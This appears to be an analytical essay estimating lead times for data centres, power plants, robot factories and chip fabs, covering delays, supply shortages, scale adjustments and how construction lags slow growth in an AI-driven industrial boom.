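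A stable forecast doesn't prove that projects are on time, since a forecaster who already expected delays has no reason to change the forecast when they happen. But SemiAnalysis has a good objection to counting announcements. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record demand of about 85 GW. Developers lose little by asking for power, much as wartime agencies lost little by asking for a better rating, so the requests greatly exceed what anyone will build. Texas has since begun to require a study fee of at least $100,000 and proof that the developer controls the site, which has slowed speculative requests.

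Knuhtsen and colleagues give details of several real delays:

| Project | Promised date | Later evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataOne for Nebius, New Jersey, first 50 MW | September 2025 | Complete in January or February 2026 | 4–5 months |
| Core Scientific for CoreWeave, 250 MW, including Denton, Texas | End of 2025 | Buildings in Denton had no chillers in late October | Unclear |
| Cloudburst, San Marcos, Texas, first 50 MW | Third quarter of 2026 | Main structure not started by June 2026 | Probably more than 3 months |
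| Oracle and STACK, New Mexico | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Oracle expects early to mid-2027, SemiAnalysis 2029 | Months or 2–3 years |

Equipment shortages explain only some of the delays. In New Jersey, late deliveries added about two months, but installing the cooling and electrical systems then took much longer than putting up the building. The first 50 MW still took only 10 or 11 months, which is fast for the industry. DataOne was late mainly because it had promised to build much faster than that. Core Scientific blamed its delays on permits, a redesign for new chips, bad weather and construction problems.

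The New Mexico project ran into problems first with its pollution permits and then with its gas supply. Its developers planned two gas-fired power plants and asked for permits that would have kept each just below the pollution threshold for stricter review. State officials found that the plants could emit far more, ordered a public hearing and postponed the decision. In April 2026 Oracle replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which pollute much less but still need gas delivered by pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route.

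In these cases, delays in 2025 and 2026 ranged from a few months to possibly three years, and the longest came from permits and a pipeline. Knuhtsen and colleagues chose the cases as examples, so they don't show how common delays are. The claim that half of the year's planned capacity is late may be true of announcements, but no good public evidence supports it for projects with land, permits and equipment on order.

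### How long shortages last

A shortage gives buyers a reason to pay for more supply. Patel and Dean point out that power generation is only about 7% of a data centre's cost. If buyers offered $200 billion instead of $100 billion for 100 GW of gas turbines, the extra $100 billion would equal 20 years of the makers' current investment across all their divisions. The makers have been cautious about expanding because they did so in the early 2000s and had far too much capacity when demand collapsed. A large enough advance payment could remove that risk.

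Higher prices bring new capacity only after a delay. Expanding production of electrical equipment takes two to three years, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Hitachi Energy announced a new plant in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 and doesn't expect to open it until 2028. Until new capacity opens, higher prices mostly determine who gets the existing output. They also encourage people to find substitutes, which can arrive sooner. Some American builders already buy transformers and circuit breakers from Chinese companies, and others order prefabricated sections that need fewer electricians on site.

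Builders can also use the existing grid more fully. Patel and Dean cite a Duke University study which found room for 76 GW of new demand if data centres agreed to reduce their power use for about 22 hours a year. That would be a large one-off gain without new power plants. As with the rental chillers, but on a much larger scale, builders would eventually use up the spare capacity and have to wait for more.

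China is the best evidence that many fast builds can run at once. Companies there build many factories every year and usually finish each one within a year. China also makes about 50 times as many solar panels as the United States and generates more than twice as much electricity. In an interview on Cheeky Pint, Musk said electricity output was growing quickly in China and nearly flat everywhere else. Suppliers, builders and utilities there are used to constant expansion, so a new project takes up a smaller share of their available capacity.

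But China took decades to build those suppliers, and another country could not copy them in a year. The Chinese evidence also doesn't show that hundreds of factories could be built at once in the 6 to 9 months that Denain and Rivière consider possible with unlimited money.

Denain and Rivière's estimate for humanoid robots shows that construction may not be the main limit. Making 10 million robots a year would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant and about 40,000 construction workers, which a large country could easily supply. But each robot needs about six planetary reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb, and the world makes only around 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 robots. If all 20 factories opened tomorrow, they would be mostly idle, like the wartime plants that lacked a few components. Allowing for such parts, Denain and Rivière consider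 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030, compared with the 10 to 30 million implied by wartime growth rates.

Capable robots could ease the shortage of workers once there are enough of them. The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. At that rate, making one for each of the 417,000 workers in the 100 GW example would take 26 years, but at 3 million a year it would take less than two months. Robots would therefore help little with the first wave of construction but could help much more with later ones. They could also help build and run the factories that make transformers and turbines, although those factories would still take time to open.

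An estimate for many simultaneous builds can sort the limits by how long they would last:

| Limit | Time to relieve it | What would relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Rental chillers | Probably months | New machines, or old ones returning from other sites |
| Construction workers in one area | Months | Higher pay, travel and temporary housing |
| Electricians nationwide | 4–5 years through apprenticeships | Training, prefabrication, later robots |
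| Transformers and gas turbines | 2–4 years | New factories, imports, other sources of power |
| Grid connections in crowded areas | Up to 10 years | New lines, flexible demand, power made on site |

A limit that lasts months can determine how many plants open in the first year, but it makes little difference to a ten-year forecast. If the limit lasts years, it affects several rounds of building, and only owners who already have the scarce item can build at record speed until it eases.

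## Estimating the shortest time for a new facility

To estimate the lead time of a new facility from a record, a forecaster can apply the earlier checks in this order:

1. Fix the dates. Name the event that starts the count, such as the first large contract, and the rate of output that ends it.
2. Choose the closest record, meaning the one with the most similar critical path, even if another is faster.
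3. Add back any asset that the record builder inherited and the new builder lacks, if creating it would delay the finish.
4. Restore the approvals that the new builder's government would not waive or let overlap with construction.
5. Replace the steps that differ, such as a longer wait for equipment or a product that nobody has made in quantity.
6. Adjust for scale.
7. Give one figure for a single favoured project and another for many projects at once.

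The corrections in steps 3 to 5 can overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. It is better to redraw the schedule. For most plants a simple version is enough:

lead time = max(P + B, E) + I + R,

where P is the preparation before work starts on site, B is the building work, E is the wait for the slowest equipment counted from the decision, I is installation and commissioning, and R is the ramp-up. If the turbines for a plant take 24 months to arrive and the building takes 12, a permit that delays groundbreaking by six months adds nothing. If the owner already has the turbines, the same permit adds six months.

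### Adjusting for scale

Scale is the hardest correction, because few builders have put up the same kind of plant in very different sizes. For AI computing, Epoch AI estimates that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in computing capacity. Its evidence is a table of what an AI company has to do at each level of spending:

| Investment in computing | What the company has to do | Lead time |
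|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Spending rises a hundredfold from the $3 billion data centre to the $300 billion chip factory, and the lead time rises by about three years, or a year and a half per tenfold increase in spending. If the comparison starts from the purchase of chips instead, the lead time rises by about 1.2 years per tenfold increase. But the critical path also changes, from the delivery of chips to the construction of a factory that makes them, so the table doesn't show how much longer a data centre ten times as big would take.

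xAI's two data centres allow a more direct test. By the company's own count, the first Colossus had 100,000 H100 chips running four months after work began. Colossus 2 reached the equivalent of 1.1 million about 15 months after xAI bought the warehouse. Eleven times the capacity took 11 months longer, very close to Epoch AI's rule. If the first count starts when xAI chose the site and ends when all the chips were probably running, the difference falls to between six and eight months.

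Another test uses Epoch AI's dated estimates of capacity at single campuses, in H100 equivalents. The last column gives the time between two dates divided by the number of tenfold increases in capacity between them. The later date for Colossus 2 is a projection, and it falls about two weeks after the date in Epoch AI's separate log of that site.

| Campus | Earlier capacity | Later capacity | Months between | Months per tenfold |
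|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Prometheus | 92,000 (October 2025) | 760,000 (May 2026) | 7.4 | 8 |
| xAI, Colossus 2 | 280,000 (October 2025) | 1,100,000 (July 2026, projected) | 8.4 | 14 |
| Oracle and OpenAI, Abilene | 130,000 (September 2025) | 510,000 (May 2026) | 7.9 | 13 |
| Amazon and Anthropic, New Carlisle | 300,000 (June 2025) | 690,000 (March 2026) | 9.0 | 25 |

These figures show how long an owner waits for the later buildings on a campus, which is not quite the same as the extra time a larger project needs. They also depend on when newer chips arrived. Still, a year per tenfold increase in size looks like a reasonable middle value for large data centres. Epoch AI's headline figure is about a year, but it also uses a figure of eight months and considers four plausible. A range of 4 to 12 months per tenfold increase seems suitable for data centres. There is no good reason to apply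 this range to car plants, since Brooks found that lead times in most industries hardly depended on size.

Epoch AI also predicted that longer lead times would slow the growth of computing, because investors would wait to see the returns on one project before paying for a larger one. It estimated that a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. The slowdown has not clearly appeared yet. Epoch AI reports that additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. That is well below the sixfold growth of 2023, but any further slowing since then is not statistically significant.

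Owners can avoid the slowdown by starting the next project early. The record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months, or grown tenfold in about 23 months. If a site ten times as large takes a year longer to build, its owner has to start it about 11 months after starting the smaller one to keep that pace. xAI started Colossus 2 ten months after the first Colossus. Growth slows only if investors refuse to commit money that early, which they may well do as the sums increase.

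### Three illustrations

The following estimates illustrate the method, and their ranges are not confidence intervals. Each favoured project has ample money, a cooperative government, an experienced builder and first claim on its suppliers.

| Facility | One favoured project | Step that sets it | Assumption that moves it most | Many at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot or car factory in China | 12–22 months | Building and equipping the production line | A tested line to copy | About 3 years |
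| 1 GW data centre with its own power plant, United States | 25–31 months | Power plant | Access to turbines | 3.5–4.5 years |
| Leading-edge chip factory in Taiwan | 31–43 months | Ramp-up | A working process to copy | 5–6 years for the last of ten |

### A robot or car factory

The closest record is Tesla's Shanghai car factory. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, the technical version of Binder's argument, gives its construction time as 168 days. If those are calendar days from groundbreaking, they end in late June 2019, almost two months before the first buildings passed inspection. If they are working days, at five a week, they end around 30 August, shortly after that inspection. Neither period includes the ramp-up.

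For a favoured project, preparation might take one to three months if the government already has land ready. Tesla took nearly three months from getting the land to breaking ground on its first Shanghai factory. Construction up to the first complete trial products might take 7 to 10 months, slightly longer than the 6 to 9 that Denain and Rivière allow. A ramp-up of four to nine months would be quick, but possible for a builder copying a production line that already works. Together, these stages would total 12 to 22 months. Tesla took 18 to 29 months, including six between the agreement and groundbreaking.

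A factory for a new kind of robot would probably take longer. Denain and Rivière base their estimate of factory space on RoboFab, a plant where Agility intends to build 10,000 humanoids a year. It currently makes between 150 and 500. The shortfall may reflect weak demand rather than difficulty running the line. But if a new design needed one to two years of ramp-up, the lead time would be 20 to 37 months.

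In Germany, Tesla took 28 months from its announcement to the first deliveries. With the same four to nine months of ramp-up, the total would be 32 to 37 months. Refitting an existing car plant avoids most of that delay. If we replace the construction time with Denain and Rivière's figure of 6 to 10 months for a full refit, the total is 11 to 22 months, about the same as for a new factory in China. But the owner would lose the plant's existing car production.

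Staffing should not add to any of these totals. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 operators, and think most could train during construction.

If many factories are built at once, the supply of reducer gearboxes becomes the limit, since making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 times the present output. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current expansion plans. They think a jump in demand could raise it 10 to 30 times by 2030, three years after the jump. The first few factories would get their parts and open on time, but the last would probably take about three years to reach their intended production rate, however quickly they were built.

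### A 1 GW data centre with its own power

Colossus 2 is the closest record, at 13 to 15 months from the purchase of the warehouse to a gigawatt. A builder on open ground would need another five to eight months to put up the first hall, and choosing and buying the site might take one or two months. Together, these stages give a lead time of 19 to 25 months with rented turbines. This estimate may be slightly too long, because crews can put up several halls at once and only the first replaces the warehouse.

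The scale rule gives an independent check. The first Colossus would have taken 12 to 17 months without an existing factory. Its 100,000 H100s need about 155 MW, and a gigawatt site needs 6.5 times as much. If each tenfold increase in power adds 12 months, the gigawatt site takes about 10 months longer, or 22 to 27 months in total. If each tenfold increase adds four months, the total is only 15 to 20 months. The estimate from Colossus 2 falls between these two results. It also fits other builders' plans, since GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that many of the largest sites are designed to reach full capacity within two years.

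Rented turbines are a temporary supply, though, and few builders could rent a gigawatt of them. The best guide to how long a permanent power plant would take is the one xAI is building at Southaven. The company planned to finish it two years after buying the site, and it may be up to five months late. Adding one or two months to find a site gives 25 to 31 months. The halls would be ready earlier but couldn't operate until the power plant was finished.

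A builder in this position would gain little by skipping an air permit, because even a six-month review like the one in Memphis would end long before the permanent turbines arrived. A disputed permit could still delay the project, as the one in New Mexico did.

An ordinary customer might wait three to four years for turbines. If installing and testing them takes another six months, the lead time is 42 to 54 months. This is also the better estimate for many projects built at once. If each 1 GW site needed 1.2 GW of turbines, as at Southaven, every 10 GW of turbines sold to data centres in a year would supply about eight sites. More sites could open if they used grid power, solar power or fuel cells.

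### A leading-edge chip factory

The builder best placed to finish quickly is an established chipmaker in Taiwan that is copying its own process and has already reserved its lithography machines. By Exyte's figures, it could start its first wafers 19 months after beginning permits and design. TSMC's chief executive estimates that raising output takes another one to two years, for a total of 31 to 43 months. In the United States, the total is 50 to 62 months because it takes 38 months to start the first wafers.

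An engineer at one of Samsung's American chip factories gives similar durations in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*: two to four years to build the factory and one to two to learn to make enough working chips. The post argues that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed would raise annual growth in advanced chip output from 14% to only about 17% or 18%.

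The engineer calls this result a guess. It is also poor evidence about the shortest possible time for a single factory, because it starts from an industry growth forecast, which depends on how many factories companies want to build. The post's stronger point is that engineers need to run real wafers, because they don't fully understand how thousands of process steps interact.

The estimate would increase most for a company with no existing process to copy. TSMC expects that a newcomer without a partner would need at least five to seven years.

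If ten companies each built a leading-edge factory at once, and each factory needed 20 EUV machines (an assumed number), they would need 200 machines in total. ASML plans to make roughly 100 a year. If half of those went to the new factories, the last factory would have its machines after four years. Installation would then take three months and ramp-up one to two years, for a total lead time of 63 to 75 months. The Samsung engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML go from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. At 200 a year, with half still going to the new factories, the last factory would have its machines after two years.

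### From lead time to growth

A growth model should use the construction lag, which is usually shorter than the lead time. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* points out that builders spend the money gradually, so the average dollar is tied up for about half of the construction period. For the robot factory, 7 to 10 months of construction therefore count as 3.5 to 5. The 4 to 9 months of ramp-up count as 2 to 4.5 if output rises steadily. Preparation ties up little money, so the total lag is about 5.5 to 9.5 months, compared with a lead time of 12 to 22 months.

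As before, suppose that an economy reinvests all its output with a lag of L years. Its capital K then grows in proportion to the capital it had L years earlier:

dK/dt = g × K(t − L).

If growth is steady, K is proportional to e^(rt), and the equation becomes

r = g × e^(−rL).

The first column of results uses g = 0.71 a year, the rate Binder's model gives for an automated economy running its factories around the clock. The second uses g = 1.42 a year, on the assumption that better methods double the rate.

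| Lag | Doubling time, g = 0.71 | Doubling time, g = 1.42 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 years | 0.49 years |
| 6 months | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 1 year | 1.5 years | 1.0 years |
| 2 years | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |

Doubling g halves the doubling time if there is no lag, but cuts it by less than a third if the lag is two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* explains that once the lag is long compared with the doubling time, growth depends mostly on the lag, and more productive machinery speeds it up only a little.

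That instalment estimates that methods redesigned for cheap robot labour could double the economy every four to eight months. Its fast scenario assumes no regulatory delay and has every industry build at the fastest pace anyone has demonstrated. It also leaves out supplier queues, so it counts the three months it takes to make a large power transformer rather than the years customers wait for one. Leaving out queues is reasonable if suppliers grow as fast as their customers. Assuming record pace in every industry is much less reasonable, because the conditions behind every record would have to hold at once.

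The simple formula works well for steady growth. The 398-industry model in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* grows at 0.79 a year with no lag and at 0.58 with a six-month lag on both structures and equipment. The formula gives 0.59 for the lagged case.

The simple model describes the start of the boom poorly. In Binder's model of the change from today's economy, a lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years delays the first doubling of energy output from 2.4 years to about 4. The next table compares the two models, starting with no plants under construction.

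| Model and lag | First doubling | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model, no lag | 0.98 years | 0.98 years |
| Simple model, 6 months | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |
| Simple model, 1 year | 2.4 years | 1.5 years |
| Binder's energy output, no lag | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Binder's energy output, 6 months | 4.1 years | 1.9 years |
| Binder's energy output, 1 year | 5.6 years | 2.2 years |

A six-month lag adds 1.7 years to Binder's first doubling but only half a year to the second. The simple model shows part of the reason. No new plant opens for the first six months, so output does not grow. By the second doubling, plants are opening continuously, and the lag matters only because their owners started building them when the economy was smaller.

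Binder's economy also begins with the wrong mix of industries. It makes plenty of consumer goods but too few machines and metals, so it has to expand the industries that make machinery before it can build power plants quickly. Each round of expansion can use the previous round's output only after the lag, so the first doubling of energy includes several lags in a row. After that the mix is nearly right, and all the industries can expand together.

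Binder gets a lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years (about 3.6 to 6 months) by assuming six months for structures and about five weeks for equipment. The upper end only just reaches the bottom of the range for the robot factory, and the lag looks much too short for power plants. If a plant takes two years to build, the average dollar is spent about a year before the plant starts operating. Other industries could still expand faster, so the first doubling of energy would probably take between four and five and a half years under Binder's other assumptions.

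Chip factories have the longest lead times of the three illustrations, but they need not limit the growth of the whole economy. In the discussion under the forum version of *AI Industrial Takeoff — Part 1*, Binder argues that chipmaking would be a small part of the capital in a fast-growing economy, so the economy could make up for long lead times by building more chipmaking capacity. At a growth rate of 0.5 a year and a lead time of three years, chipmakers would have to start factories for an economy about 4.5 times as large as the present one. They could do that if they expected the growth and their toolmakers had expanded too. In the first three years of a sudden boom, however, the only new chip factories to open would be those started before it began.
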